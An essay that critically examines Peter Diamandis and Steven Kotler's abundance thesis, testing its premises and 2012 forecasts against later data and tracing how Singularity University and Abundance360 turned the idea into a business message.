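# Peter Diamandis's Abundance Thesis and Singularity University

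## What Diamandis and Kotler mean by abundance

The abundance thesis is the claim that fast-improving technologies can meet the basic needs of everyone on Earth within a generation. Peter Diamandis, an American entrepreneur, and Steven Kotler, a science journalist, set it out in their bestseller *Abundance: The Future Is Better Than You Think*, published in February 2012.

Diamandis has degrees in molecular genetics and aerospace engineering from MIT and a medical degree from Harvard, according to the biography on Barnes & Noble's *Abundance* page. He founded the X PRIZE Foundation, a nonprofit that runs prize contests for inventions. Past winners have built reusable spacecraft and equipment for cleaning oil off the sea. Diamandis and Kotler met when Kotler wrote about the foundation for *GQ* in 2000. Diamandis also co-founded Singularity University with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.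 The university runs courses on fast-improving technologies and made abundance its public message.

Diamandis and Kotler have written four books together. *Abundance* is about the needs of the world's population. *Bold* (2015) is a guide for entrepreneurs that describes the stages a technology passes through once it becomes digital. *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020) covers the effects of several technologies on particular industries. *We Are as Gods* was published in April 2026, and its Kirkus reviewer called it a "self-help manifesto for an AI-shaped future". Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's *Abundance* (2025) makes a separate argument about American rules that block new housing and infrastructure.

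### The definition

*Abundance* (Diamandis and Kotler, 2012) describes abundance as "providing all with a life of possibility", a line quoted on Goodreads' *Abundance Quotes* page, rather than a life of luxury with Trump Towers, Mercedes-Benz and Gucci for all. People have a life of possibility when finding food, water and medicine no longer fills their days. They would instead spend their days "dreaming and doing, not scrapping and scraping", a phrase from the book that Kate Vander Wiede quoted in her review for The Christian Science Monitor.

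Diamandis and Kotler considered the two usual measures of poverty as ways to define abundance and rejected both. An absolute poverty line counts the people whose income falls below a fixed sum, but that sum varies too much between countries to provide a single worldwide target. In 2008 the World Bank raised its international line from $1 to $1.25 a day, which comes to $390 a year for someone who works six days a week. In the same year the United States counted 39.1 million people as poor using an income line of $10,400, nearly 27 times as much.

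A relative poverty line compares a person's income with the average in the same economy. Diamandis and Kotler object that this leaves out what the money can buy. Most poor Americans have electricity, running water and a telephone. A Somali living on less than $1.25 a day who was given the same things would be very rich by local standards. Relative poverty lines and absolute ones, such as $1.25 a day, also become harder to interpret over long periods. Diamandis and Kotler report that 99% of Americans below the poverty line have electricity, running water, a flush toilet and a refrigerator, and 70% have air conditioning. The richest Americans of a century earlier had few of these comforts.

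Diamandis and Kotler define abundance by goods and services rather than income, so inequality is not part of the definition either. The world is abundant in this sense if everyone gets enough water, food, power and medical care, however much more the rich have.

### The pyramid

Diamandis and Kotler turn the idea into targets with a three-level abundance pyramid, modeled on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's pyramid of human needs. Maslow arranged those needs in five levels and held that people must satisfy the lower ones before they can move up.

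Water, food and shelter form the base of Diamandis and Kotler's pyramid. Each person needs three to five litres of clean drinking water a day, and another 25 litres for bathing, cooking and cleaning. Each also needs 2,000 or more calories of balanced food, with a full complement of vitamins and minerals. They write that vitamin A alone would remove the main cause of preventable blindness in children. They set no number for shelter, but describe it as a durable home that keeps out the weather and has adequate light, ventilation and sanitation. When they wrote, 837 million people lived in slums, and the United Nations expected two billion by 2050. Shelter still gets the least attention of any part of the pyramid. The updated edition of *Abundance* (Diamandis and Kotler, 2014) has a chapter each on water, food, energy, education, health care and freedom, but none on housing.

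These amounts look modest from a rich country, but Diamandis and Kotler expect them to have large effects because they see the problems of poverty as a row of dominoes, in which solving one helps solve others. Their main example is water. Clean water would prevent many of the deaths from diarrhoea, which killed 1.8 million children a year. It would also free the hours that women and children spend fetching water and save the firewood used to boil it. Sub-Saharan Africa would avoid a loss that they put at 5% of its GDP.

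Critics often reply that saving so many lives would increase the population and make every shortage worse. Diamandis and Kotler grant that the population would rise at first, but they argue that birth rates fall once children survive, because parents who expect to lose children have more of them. Moroccan women had 7.8 children on average in 1971, and 2.7 after the country had improved its water, sanitation, health care and women's rights. Because all four improved together, the case doesn't show how much clean water contributed, but it is evidence against the idea that better survival must lead to runaway growth.

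The middle level holds energy, education, and information and communication. The authors group these together because they allow people to specialise and to trade with one another, which the authors regard as one of the great sources of wealth in history. Of the three, only energy gets a numerical target, and the sum behind it is worth following. It starts from a household in Nigeria, where five people typically share one room. The authors allow this household:

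- four 60-watt light bulbs
- an efficient refrigerator (150 watts)
- an electric stove with two burners (1,200 watts)
- two fans and two laptops
- a television, a DVD player and a radio
- chargers for five mobile phones

They put the peak load at 1.73 kilowatts. With average use of each appliance, a household would use 8.7 kilowatt-hours per day, as much as running everything at once for about five hours. The stove matters most. They estimate that electric stoves would remove 4% of the global burden of disease by ending the indoor smoke from wood, dung and crop waste, which some 3.5 billion people were burning for cooking, heat and light.

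Diamandis and Kotler describe their target of 8.7 kilowatt-hours a day as about a quarter of what an average American household uses, but their own figures support this only per person. The American household in their comparison has 2.6 members and uses 16.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or 6.3 per person, excluding gas and oil for heating. Five Nigerians sharing 8.7 kilowatt-hours would have 1.7 each, a little over a quarter of the American figure. Per household, the target is more than half the American level.

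Diamandis and Kotler's goal in education is for every child to learn reading, writing, mathematics, life skills and critical thinking, increasingly through computers and phones. They considered communication the goal closest to being met. Nigeria had 500,000 landlines for 134 million people in 2001, and 30 million mobile subscribers by 2007. Based on such growth, they were already describing "a world of information and communication abundance" in 2012.

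Health and freedom are at the top. Health means, first, an end to deaths from diseases that doctors can already prevent or treat. Pneumonia caused 19% of deaths among children under five, although the drugs against it were generic, cheap and plentiful. Diamandis and Kotler conclude that the obstacle is diagnosis or distribution, and they place their hopes in the "lab on a chip", a phone-sized device that would run dozens of tests on a drop of blood. The example is awkward for them because the world already had inexpensive technology to meet this need and was not meeting it.

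Diamandis and Kotler follow the economist Amartya Sen, who held that political freedom and sustainable development go together, so they treat some freedom as a precondition of abundance. They also expect communication technology to produce more freedom, and point to the Iranian protesters who used Twitter in 2009 when other channels were down. They do not say how much freedom would be enough. Their targets become vaguer towards the top of the pyramid. A survey could establish how many people get 28 litres of water or 8.7 kilowatt-hours, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that the world had reached their goal for freedom.

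### The date

In the opening chapter, Diamandis and Kotler ask the reader to imagine nine billion people with clean water, nutritious food, affordable housing, personalised education, first-rate medical care and clean energy. They say humanity will be able to provide these "[w]ithin a generation". In the chapter on the pyramid, as quoted by a columnist for the trade magazine TWICE, they say everything in the pyramid "should be achievable" within 25 years, with noticeable change possible in ten. They also name a specific year, 2035.

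On his website, Diamandis has since placed abundance "in the decade ahead", so the date depends on when someone reads it. For a reader in late 2026, it would be 2036, which is close to the original deadline.

In *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler (2026) go further and report success. They restate their 2012 prediction as one about "the ability to meet the basic needs of every person", and write that technology "has made good on this promise". As evidence they cite rising income per head and better access to food, energy, communications, education and health care. These gains show progress towards the 2012 targets, but not that everyone has reached them. Their wording does not strictly require that, because the world can have the ability to meet a need without meeting it for everyone. In 2012, for example, childhood pneumonia was already treatable, but not every child with it received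 treatment.

Four months after the book came out, Diamandis treated the matter as less settled. In August 2026 he asked his followers on X how technology companies could regain the public's trust. In *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem*, Diamandis (2026) wrote that the best answer was a call to "prove out the abundance thesis" in health, housing, education and the cost of living. Three of these four areas, including housing, are in the pyramid. A defender could fairly read the post as being about Americans and their bills, whereas the promise of 2012 was mainly about the world's poor.

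### Three claims under one word

Much of the difficulty in judging the thesis comes from the word "abundance", which people use for at least three claims:

- **Meeting needs:** the world can supply everyone with the basics.
- **Near-free goods:** most products will come to cost almost nothing.
- **The end of scarcity:** people will no longer have to give up one thing in order to have another.

These claims are more independent than they look. A country can meet everyone's basic needs at ordinary prices if incomes rise or the government pays. Cheap goods may not reach the people who lack them, as happened with the pneumonia drugs. And if most products were free, people would still compete for land in the best places. Each claim therefore needs different evidence. Surveys of nutrition and water supply are the right test for the claim about needs, and price data for the claim about near-free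 goods. It is less clear what would establish an end to scarcity.

*Abundance* (2012) mainly defends the claim about basic needs. The figures it gives in litres, calories and kilowatt-hours are all minimums. In a February 2012 interview with Kirkus Reviews, Kotler likewise said the aim was to bring people to the point where "basic needs are essentially taken care of".

Yet both authors also promised more. Earlier in that interview, Kotler said that technology would "enable every human to have what only the very rich can have today". The first chapter of *Abundance* promises goods and services to all who need them, then adds in a separate sentence, "Or desire them." The addition matters because people's wants, unlike their need for water, have no obvious limit.

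 Those three words stretch a promise about minimum amounts into something close to an end of scarcity.

Diamandis and Kotler write that, seen through technology, "few resources are truly scarce; they're mainly inaccessible". In 2012, a reviewer for Kirkus Reviews contrasted this with the capitalist tenet that resources are scarce, and found the book "a touch starry-eyed". In context, their claim is narrower. Sunlight and seawater are plentiful, but people lack cheap ways to turn them into power and drinking water. Cheaper methods would make power and drinking water easier to get, but the solar panels and desalination plants would still cost money.

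The larger claims became more prominent in the later books. *Bold* named the fall of prices towards zero "demonetization" and made it one of the regular stages of digital technology. *We Are as Gods* opens with quotations from technology executives, which Diamandis and Kotler present as a sign of how far their idea has spread. In one, Elon Musk predicts that everyone will have everything they want and that the cost of goods and services "will trend to zero". A few pages later, Diamandis and Kotler describe their own 2012 prediction as one about basic needs, but they do not remark on the difference. In a June 2026 post, Diamandis contrasted abundance with scarcity itself. That is a much more demanding comparison than the one that began the 2012 book, between a life of possibility and a life spent on survival.

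## The argument that technology ends scarcity, and the objections

The case for abundance depends on five premises. Diamandis and Kotler don't list them together, and the third comes from *Bold*, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most resources are hard to reach rather than scarce, and technology brings them within reach.
2. Once a technology becomes digital, its performance improves exponentially.
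3. Digital products pass through a regular series of stages, the six Ds, and end up nearly free and widely available.
4. Do-it-yourself inventors, rich philanthropists and poor people newly online will use these tools to solve the problems of poverty.
5. People doubt all this mainly because the human brain and the news media favour bad news.

### Scarce, or only out of reach

Diamandis and Kotler begin with aluminium. It makes up 8.3% of the Earth's crust by weight but binds so readily to oxygen that it never occurs there as a pure metal. In the mid-1800s it was so precious that Napoleon III gave his guests of honour aluminium cutlery and the others gold. A French chemist cut the price by 90% in 1854. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found a way to extract the metal with electricity, and it became cheap enough to throw away, although the amount in the ground had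 not changed.

They apply the same reasoning to energy and water. About half of the 174 petawatts of sunlight that strike the atmosphere reach the surface, which is over 5,000 times the roughly 16 terawatts people were using in 2008. About 97% of the world's water is salty, so cheap desalination would make an enormous supply usable.

The physics is right, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks the planet is literally running out of energy. But the word "inaccessible" covers many obstacles, starting with cost. In his TED2012 talk, *Abundance is our future*, Diamandis (2012) praised the Slingshot, a purifier the size of a small refrigerator that makes 1,000 litres of drinking water a day from any source for under two cents a litre. At two cents a litre, the 28 litres a day in the abundance pyramid would cost 56 cents, nearly half the income of a person living on $1.25 a day. Drinking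 water alone would cost a more manageable six cents or so.

Access also depends on institutions. Nigeria's mobile phone boom is one of the best examples in the 2012 book, and Diamandis and Kotler themselves report that the government began encouraging competition among wireless companies in 2001, just before the boom.

Chet Bowers, an American writer on education and ecology, objected to the idea of universal needs. In *Review of Abundance* (2014), he argued that different cultures meet their needs in different ways, many of them through barter, shared skills and knowledge passed down in person. He called these the "cultural commons". He thought digital products draw people out of the commons and into a money economy that does more damage to nature. Diamandis and Kotler acknowledge that American consumption is unsustainable, but Bowers found no proposal from them for reducing it.

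Bowers's objection is weak when applied to the base of the pyramid. Children need clean water in every culture, and he acknowledges that some traditions involve exploitation. He is more persuasive about the upper levels, where people will use a device designed in California only if it fits local ideas about illness or schooling.

Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace International, made the ecological case at TED2012 shortly before Diamandis spoke. Gilding (2012), in *The Earth is full*, told the audience that humanity had passed the limits of what the planet could cheaply supply. Diamandis answered that people are good at seeing problems far ahead and that "ultimately we knock them down". The host then asked for a show of hands, and the 1,500 people present split about evenly, according to Gilding's essay in RenewEconomy's *Will the techno-optimists save the world?*

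Gilding's main argument in the essay was that a technology can end the cause of a harm too late to prevent it, because carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for decades after its release and emptied aquifers recover slowly. He also thought the smartphone was a misleading model because it was a "toy technology" that threatened no powerful industry, whereas clean energy had to displace an oil business worth $3 trillion a year. He expected that to take many decades unless governments intervened, while Diamandis looked mainly to markets.

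Both men can claim some support from solar power. It became far cheaper, as Diamandis expected, but German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy paid for much of the early growth. The economic crisis that Gilding thought was already under way did not arrive in the form he described. His point about delay still holds for the climate. The aluminium story doesn't address it, because nobody needed aluminium by a certain date.

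### Moore's law and its reach

In *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler define an exponential technology as one that regularly doubles in performance while its price falls. They attribute this pattern to engineers using faster computers to design faster computers, and say that anything engineers can express in ones and zeros then improves as well. Such growth is hard to picture. Thirty one-metre steps cover thirty metres, but if the first step were one metre and each one after it doubled in length, thirty steps would go around the Earth 26 times.

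The standard example is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and expected this to continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. Diamandis and Kotler reported both statements correctly in 2012, though they also gave the law as a doubling every 18 months, a popular version that Moore did not propose.

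Their 2026 account is less careful. Diamandis and Kotler now write that Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of "integrated circuits" on a chip was doubling every 18 months. Moore was counting components, which were doubling every year. On the next page they call the law a "yearly doubling". Small differences in the period compound. Over ten years, doubling every year gives a 1,024-fold gain, every 18 months about 100-fold, and every two years 32-fold.

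They also say that the rise in computing power sped up to tenfold a year between 2012 and 2022. Ten years at that rate would be a ten-billion-fold gain, and no chip improved nearly that much. The figure makes sense only if it describes how much computing people bought and linked together for their largest projects. That growth costs more money every year, so it doesn't meet the definition, which requires a falling price.

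The 2012 comparison between a portable computer and a phone has a similar problem. The Osborne Executive of 1982 weighed nearly 13 kilograms and cost about $2,500. The first iPhone, 25 years later, had 150 times the processing speed at a tenth of the price and a hundredth of the weight. Diamandis and Kotler multiply these together to get an improvement of 150,000 times. Speed per dollar, which leaves out weight, improved 1,500 times, doubling about every 28 months. The phone also had over 100,000 times as much memory. Progress was extraordinary on any of these measures, but its rate depends heavily on the measure.

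Beyond computers, Ray Kurzweil found exponential growth in internet traffic, American telephone lines and the amount of data a dollar of magnetic storage could hold, all of which involve moving or storing information. Solar panels have also become cheaper very quickly, though their price tends to fall as manufacturers gain experience rather than on a fixed timetable.

Aluminium doesn't follow the exponential curve. Its price fell in two large steps, and smelting a kilogram still takes about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the price can't stay below the cost of that electricity. Houses require materials, labour and land. Software can make house design more efficient, but bricks don't double in quality every two years, and nobody can manufacture more land in a city centre. Care faces a different problem, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When workers in other industries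 become more productive, their wages rise, and employers of nurses and teachers must raise pay to keep them. If a nurse still can't look after more patients than before, care becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

None of this rules out a breakthrough. Factories could build houses, and robots may take over some care work. But people would have to demonstrate these new achievements, and Moore's law gives little reason to expect them by a particular date. Moore gave a talk in 2003 called "No Exponential Is Forever".

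### The six Ds

The six Ds describe how the curve is supposed to change a product. Photography is the usual example. Once engineers had *digitized* the photograph, its quality could improve with computing power, but for years the growth was *deceptive* because the pictures were so poor. Digital cameras then improved enough to be *disruptive*, and film companies lost their market. The camera *dematerialized* into the phone. Taking one more picture then cost almost nothing, so photography was *demonetized*, and with billions of phones in use it was *democratized*.

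The deceptive stage is the most useful idea of the six. In a passage that Quotewise attributes to Diamandis, digital camera resolution starts at 0.01 megapixels with Kodak's first model and doubles to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, which all look like zero to a casual observer. The seventh doubling brings it to 1.28 megapixels and the tenth to 10.24. A manager who drew a straight line through the early figures would have badly underestimated the later ones.

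This stage is much easier to recognise afterwards, though. A technology with poor results may be about to improve rapidly or may stay poor, and the six Ds provide no way to tell which. Investors in failed inventions have often believed they were in the deceptive stage. Further doublings also stop being useful at some point. The Quotewise passage continues to a millionfold improvement twenty doublings after the first megapixel, but hardly anyone needs a photograph with a million megapixels.

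Demonetization doesn't help people who can't afford the devices and services it depends on. At TED2012, Diamandis listed satellite navigation, video cameras, and libraries of books and music as things that had once cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars and now came inside a phone. That is a real gain for anyone with a phone, but the phone, its electricity and the data connection still cost money.

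### Inventors, philanthropists and the rising billion

Diamandis and Kotler do not think that technology will do the work by itself. They name three groups of people who will apply it.

Diamandis's do-it-yourself inventors include Burt Rutan, whose small company sent a pilot to space, and Craig Venter, whose firm sequenced the human genome for under $100 million while the government project spent $1.5 billion. By Diamandis's own account, Venter built on earlier work, so his team's speed is little evidence of what small groups can do alone. Diamandis also pointed to Foldit, an online game in which amateurs worked out how proteins fold and the best player was an executive assistant at a clinic in Manchester. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program has since done far better, so the advantage in that field has returned to a large company.

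The "technophilanthropists" are people who made fortunes in technology and spend them on global problems, as Bill Gates does on malaria. The third group, which Diamandis considers the most important, is the "rising billion", the world's poorest people as they come online. He expected them to bring ideas and tens of trillions of dollars of economic activity. Some early evidence supported a more modest version of this claim. About 60,000 Kenyans found work in seven years through a mobile-phone job service, and Zambian farmers who used phones to buy seed and fertiliser raised their profits by almost 20%.

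A reviewer for the Stanford Social Innovation Review accused Diamandis and Kotler of having "devastatingly mistaken symptoms for problems". On water, for example, they acknowledge that a project needs community support and that maintenance workers need a reason to turn up. The reviewer complained that they treat these needs as settled and go back to looking for a better machine, even though support and maintenance were the hard part.

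The reviewer's test case was One Laptop per Child, which Nicholas Negroponte of MIT founded to give every schoolchild in the world a simple computer. The reviewer said Diamandis and Kotler praised the programme "despite a complete lack of evidence of positive impact".

Julian Cristia and colleagues tested the programme in a randomised trial in some 300 rural primary schools in Peru and published their first results in 2012, the year *Abundance* came out. The laptops raised the number of computers from about one for every eight pupils to more than one each. After about 15 months, pupils with laptops did no better in mathematics or language than those without, although they did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning. *Laptops in the Long Run*, a later study by Santiago Cueto and colleagues, followed pupils from 531 Peruvian schools for up to ten years. The pupils became better at using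 computers, but their schoolwork and reasoning did not improve. Teachers made little use of the laptops in class.

These results show that the reviewer was largely right. Diamandis and Kotler's one reasonable reply is that most of the Peruvian schools had no internet connection, which their own hopes for education depend on. We can therefore learn little about online lessons from the trials. But the trials are evidence against Negroponte's view, which Diamandis and Kotler quote with approval in their 2012 book, that children with suitable tools will largely teach themselves.

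### Pessimism as a bias

Diamandis and Kotler offer a psychological explanation for why so many people find abundance hard to believe. The amygdala, a part of the brain that detects danger, gives priority to threats. News organisations compete to engage it, and Diamandis reckoned that over 90% of the articles in *The Washington Post* were pessimistic. People then remember whatever confirms their fears. In 2026 they added that the brain predicts the future from past experience, which works badly when change is fast.

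People may well be too gloomy about the state of the world for these reasons, and a survey can test whether they are by comparing their beliefs about, say, child mortality with the actual figures. But this bias is not evidence that a particular forecast is right. A frightened person may still be correct about the climate, and Diamandis and Kotler concede that such biases could be an advantage if disaster really were close.

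Hope also has psychological explanations. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot spoke at TED2012 about "optimism bias", the tendency to expect things to turn out well, and Gilding used it in RenewEconomy to explain the appeal of Diamandis's message. The 2012 book itself introduces Daniel Kahneman's "illusion of validity", which applies to futurists at least as much as to pessimists. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman kept making confident predictions about which recruits would become good officers, even though the records showed that the predictions were nearly worthless.

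The book's main example of a false alarm is acid rain, which did not kill forests on the scale people feared in the 1970s. But Diamandis and Kotler report that the panic in the United States led to amendments to the Clean Air Act and catalytic converters in cars, and that sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 26 million tons in 1980 to 11.4 million in 2008. By this account, the pessimists helped prevent what they predicted. The case also supports Gilding's view that governments have to push for change.

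### How the 2012 figures have held up

Later data can help settle the argument between optimists and pessimists. The table compares figures from around 2012 with later estimates from the UN's food agency (FAO), the World Health Organization and UNICEF, and the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026).

| Measure | Around 2012 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Undernourished people | 925 million | 673 million (2024) |
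| People without safe or basic drinking water | 884 million | 703 million (2022) |
| People without basic sanitation | 2.6 billion | 1.5 billion (2022) |
| People online | just under 2 billion (2010) | 6.3 billion (2026, ITU) |

The trend in hunger is worse than it appears in the table, because the FAO has changed its methods since it published the figure of 925 million. Its revised estimate for 2010 is about 600 million. Measured consistently, the number of hungry people has risen slightly since then, although the world's population has grown too.

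Water and sanitation have clearly improved. The share of people without basic sanitation has roughly halved, though the definitions changed somewhat over that period. But the pyramid's standard is clean water, and "basic" water may be contaminated or come from a source some distance away. By the stricter measure of safely managed services, 2.1 billion people lacked drinking water and 3.4 billion lacked sanitation in 2024, according to WHO and UNICEF.

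The internet forecast was close. Diamandis and Kotler expected three billion more people online within eight years, and Diamandis told the TED audience that there would be five billion by 2020. ITU's estimate for 2021 was 4.9 billion, so he was about a year early. The same book also predicted that the great majority of humanity would be on the web by the end of 2013, which was badly wrong, as the actual share was about 39%.

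The people still offline are also evidence about the first premise. Wang (2026), reporting ITU data for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, puts internet use at 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Yet 97% of the world's people live within range of at least a 3G network, so most of the two billion people offline could pick up a signal. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) pointed to gaps in affordability and quality. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone.

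The 2012 book cites the science writer Matt Ridley's estimate that the number of people in absolute poverty would reach zero in 2035 if it kept falling at the same rate. Diamandis and Kotler thought it might not fall quite so far. The World Bank put the number at 808 million in 2025, about one person in ten, using a higher poverty line of $3 a day. Reaching zero by 2035 now looks very unlikely.

The book also describes Masdar, a planned city in Abu Dhabi that would soon house 50,000 people with no cars, waste or carbon emissions, at a cost of $20 billion. When Diamandis visited in 2009, he found a few trailers in the desert. In 2016, the original completion date, *The Guardian* reported that the managers had given up on zero carbon and that only about 300 people, all students, lived there. The city has grown since. Diamandis and Kotler were only reporting someone else's plan, but the case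 matters to their argument because the project fell short even though Abu Dhabi had plenty of sunlight, seawater and money.

Evidence that conditions improved does not show that exponential technology was the cause. It plainly was for the internet, but the largest single effort in sanitation was probably the Indian government's campaign from 2014 to 2019, which paid for about 100 million toilets, and toilets are not an exponential technology. Much of the earlier fall in poverty took place in China. The 2012 book quotes the Swedish health researcher Hans Rosling, who credited Mao Zedong with bringing China health and Deng Xiaoping with bringing it money. Light became cheaper long before computers existed. An hour of light from a tallow candle took over six hours' work to pay for in the early 1800s, while an hour from a paraffin lamp took 15 minutes' work in the 1880s.

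The journalist Katie Hafner, reviewing the authors' 2020 book for Undark, found the same habit of crediting technology alone. The book suggests that one company's drug raised the number of Americans living with pulmonary hypertension, a lung disorder, from 2,000 to 40,000. Two specialists told Hafner that greater awareness and earlier diagnosis had also contributed.

This makes the authors' 2026 claim of success hard to accept as it stands. Digital technology deserves some credit for rising living standards, but they count nearly all the improvement as evidence for their thesis.

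Diamandis and Kotler have also changed the list of technologies they are scoring. In *We Are as Gods* (2026), they say that *Abundance* examined ten technologies, including blockchain (the shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin), augmented reality and virtual reality. The list in the first chapter of *Abundance* (2012) has none of these three, but it does have nanotechnology, which the 2026 list omits. Blockchain features heavily in their 2020 book, so they may have misremembered. For checking the 2012 predictions, the 2012 list is the better one to use.

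## How abundance became Singularity University's message

Singularity University is a company that sells courses, conferences and support for start-ups. It is not accredited and grants no degrees. "Singularity" is Kurzweil's word for a time when machine intelligence will so far exceed our own that nobody today can picture the result.

Diamandis and Kurzweil proposed the university in 2008 to a gathering of Silicon Valley executives and investors. According to Abundance360, a membership programme that Diamandis runs within the university, Google's co-founder Larry Page gave an unplanned speech supporting the idea. Page complained that almost nobody works on anything that could change the world, and said people needed training in how to do it. Kurzweil announced the university, then a nonprofit, at the TED conference in 2009. It held its first summer programme that year at NASA's Ames Research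 Center in California.

Early visitors to Singularity University disagreed about it. In *A crash course in emerging technologies*, Gelles (2009) described "a small band of futurists" in a one-room office and called their project "pseudo-academic". Vivek Wadhwa, a writer on entrepreneurship, had doubted that people in Silicon Valley could think big enough to solve global problems, since most founders there seemed busy with Facebook and Twitter apps. In *Maybe There is Hope for Silicon Valley (and the World) After All*, Wadhwa (2010) wrote that he was "blown away" after a few hours at the university.

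### From grand challenges to abundance

In those years the university's purpose was to solve humanity's "grand challenges", such as hunger and disease. The 2012 book used the word "abundance" for the world that would follow if the university succeeded.

The book also owed much to the university. In the authors' note, Diamandis traces the idea of abundance to his work there and at the X PRIZE Foundation. The fifth chapter presents Kurzweil and his growth curves. The afterword directs readers to the university's courses and to a newsletter run with the university, so readers persuaded by the argument could become customers.

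The university became a business in 2013, when its founders set up a for-profit company, Singularity Education Group, which took over the name. The company is a benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to consider the public good as well as shareholders' returns.

Abundance has since become Singularity University's official mission. The organization now says it has inspired over 200,000 leaders to join in "creating a future of abundance". Abundance360 counts only some 20,000 graduates, so the larger figure must include many people with a looser connection. In an August 2025 press release, Singularity University (2025) stated its mission in two different ways, as creating a future of abundance and as creating "futuremakers", people who shape the world rather than watch it.

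### A promise for each audience

Singularity University asked its students to design a project that could benefit a billion people within ten years, in a field such as medicine, transport or energy. Fortune's *A different kind of incubator* (2013) described this brief, and the university repeated the aim at its opening ceremony in 2014. Some projects became companies, and the university's start-up lab gave them office space, mentors and access to former students in return for a 3% stake. A typical accelerator took as much as 6% and paid the founders about $10,000 plus a bonus.

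Diamandis soon presented the aim as a way to make money. "If you want to become a billionaire, help a billion people," he said in *How exponential technologies will disrupt the world*, a 2015 World Economic Forum video for business and political leaders. He added that the world's biggest problems were also its biggest business opportunities.

A founder who helped a billion people would need to gain only one dollar from each to become a billionaire, so the arithmetic is less far-fetched than it looks. But customers have to be able to pay, and the people with the most urgent needs usually have the least money. A company that supplied clean water to a billion poor people might do immense good and still lose money on every litre. A founder can also become a billionaire without meeting any need in the abundance pyramid.

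Executives heard a warning in the same video. Kodak had 140,000 employees and was worth $28 billion in 1996, but it went bankrupt in 2012 after failing to see what would become of the digital camera, which it had invented. That same year, Facebook bought Instagram, which had 13 employees, for $1 billion. The story is a good reason to pay attention to new technology, but it is weaker support for the thesis about basic needs, because a new way of sharing photographs doesn't provide food or housing.

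At the university's Global Summit in 2016, Diamandis spoke about scarce things becoming abundant. Singularity University describes a presentation of his that begins with nearly all the human needs in the pyramid: water, food, energy, health care, education, communication and freedom. It ends with strategic advice for companies, which "must evolve or they will die".

Abundance360 pitches abundance to investors as a market. It advertises an early look at new companies, and its recent marketing emphasizes longevity more than water or food.

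### Has any start-up reached a billion people?

Singularity University challenged its students to start companies that would help a billion people within ten years. That deadline passed in 2019 for the first class, which graduated in 2009, and in 2024 for the students of 2014. No independent count shows that any of the university's start-ups has met the goal.

Getaround, a service through which people rent out their own cars, came out of the 2009 programme and is probably the best known of these companies. It expanded to Europe and listed on the New York Stock Exchange, but closed its American business in 2025. Matternet, founded in 2011, set out to deliver goods by drone in poor countries without good roads. Its best-known services have carried medical samples for hospitals in Switzerland and the United States. Both companies built working services, but neither came close to reaching a billion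 people.

Singularity University prefers to measure its start-ups by the money they raise, and has reported that the companies in its portfolio had together raised nearly $1 billion. That total reflects what investors hope for, which may have little to do with how many people the companies have helped. The university also argues that such companies need "longer runways", because they often have to create a new industry or wait for new regulations. This is a fair point about medicine or energy, where trials and permits take years, but it is also a good reason to doubt the ten-year deadline the university had given its students.

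The target was achievable for a free app. WhatsApp, founded in 2009, had a billion users by early 2016, and Instagram reached a billion in about eight years. Neither came from the university, and both spread through phones that people already owned. A water purifier is harder to spread that quickly because it has to be built, shipped and repaired.

### *Bold* and its reviewers

In *Bold* (2015), Diamandis and Kotler turned the thesis into advice for founders. They begin with the technologies and the six Ds, so that a reader can join an industry before it is disrupted. They then discuss the psychology of people who take on very large projects, drawing on Diamandis's experience of starting about 15 companies. The last part explains how to raise money from the public, give tasks to online volunteers, run a prize contest and build a community of supporters.

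Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, wrote in a blurb reproduced by the publisher, Simon & Schuster, that *Abundance* showed where the world could be in 20 years and that *Bold* was "a roadmap for entrepreneurs to help us get there". In another blurb, Kurzweil wrote that he and Diamandis had based the university on exponential change and "learn by doing", and that *Bold* explained how to apply both.

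Reviewers liked the practical advice better than the tone. Kirkus Reviews (2014) found parts of the book "self-promotive and boastful" but recommended it as a playbook. The reviewer in strategy+business' *The Race Goes to the Bold* (2015) wondered whether the TED talk or the book had come first, and thought the authors were asking for "a fearlessness that borders on hubris". The Los Angeles Times' *‘Bold’ offers entrepreneurs a chutzpah-filled guide for thinking big* (2015) warned that predictions like the book's easily turn to hype in a boom, though its reviewer still thought them worth considering. The same review mentioned Diamandis's latest venture, which planned to mine asteroids but had not mined any when a blockchain company bought it in 2018.

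Wadhwa, then a colleague of Diamandis's at the university and a fellow at Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance, criticized *Bold* in a January 2015 review for *The Washington Post*. He wrote that the book "looks only on the bright side" and overlooks some of the risks of exponential technologies, especially the legal and ethical dilemmas they create.

Wadhwa accepted most of the thesis. He expected medical devices, 3D printers and solar energy to become very cheap, and was certain that entrepreneurs could improve the lives of billions. In a passage that the *New Zealand Herald* reprinted, he wrote that "social consciousness" still had to advance so that technologies would serve humankind and not only make their founders and owners rich. He doubted that inventions would benefit people almost automatically, as the billionaire slogan implies.

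The charge of ignoring risk fits *Bold* better than the 2012 book, which has an appendix on dangers such as bioterrorism and cybercrime. But an appendix is easy to leave out of a talk, and a guide for founders offers even less reason to dwell on what may go wrong.

### Abundance360

Diamandis founded Abundance360 in 2013, the year after *Abundance* came out. His personal coach, Dan Sullivan, suggested that he commit to running it for 25 years, so it is due to end in 2038. Abundance360 expects that by that year "superhuman AI" will be everywhere, human ageing will be reversible and brains will connect directly to computers. One of its ten published beliefs is that "exponential technologies create abundance".

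The programme is part of the university, which advertises it as its highest level, but Diamandis still leads it and chooses much of what members hear. It has more than 600 members. Many run companies with a value or annual revenue of $10 million to $10 billion; the programme does not specify which measure it uses. Members attend a four-day summit, in person or online, and regular workshops and discussion groups.

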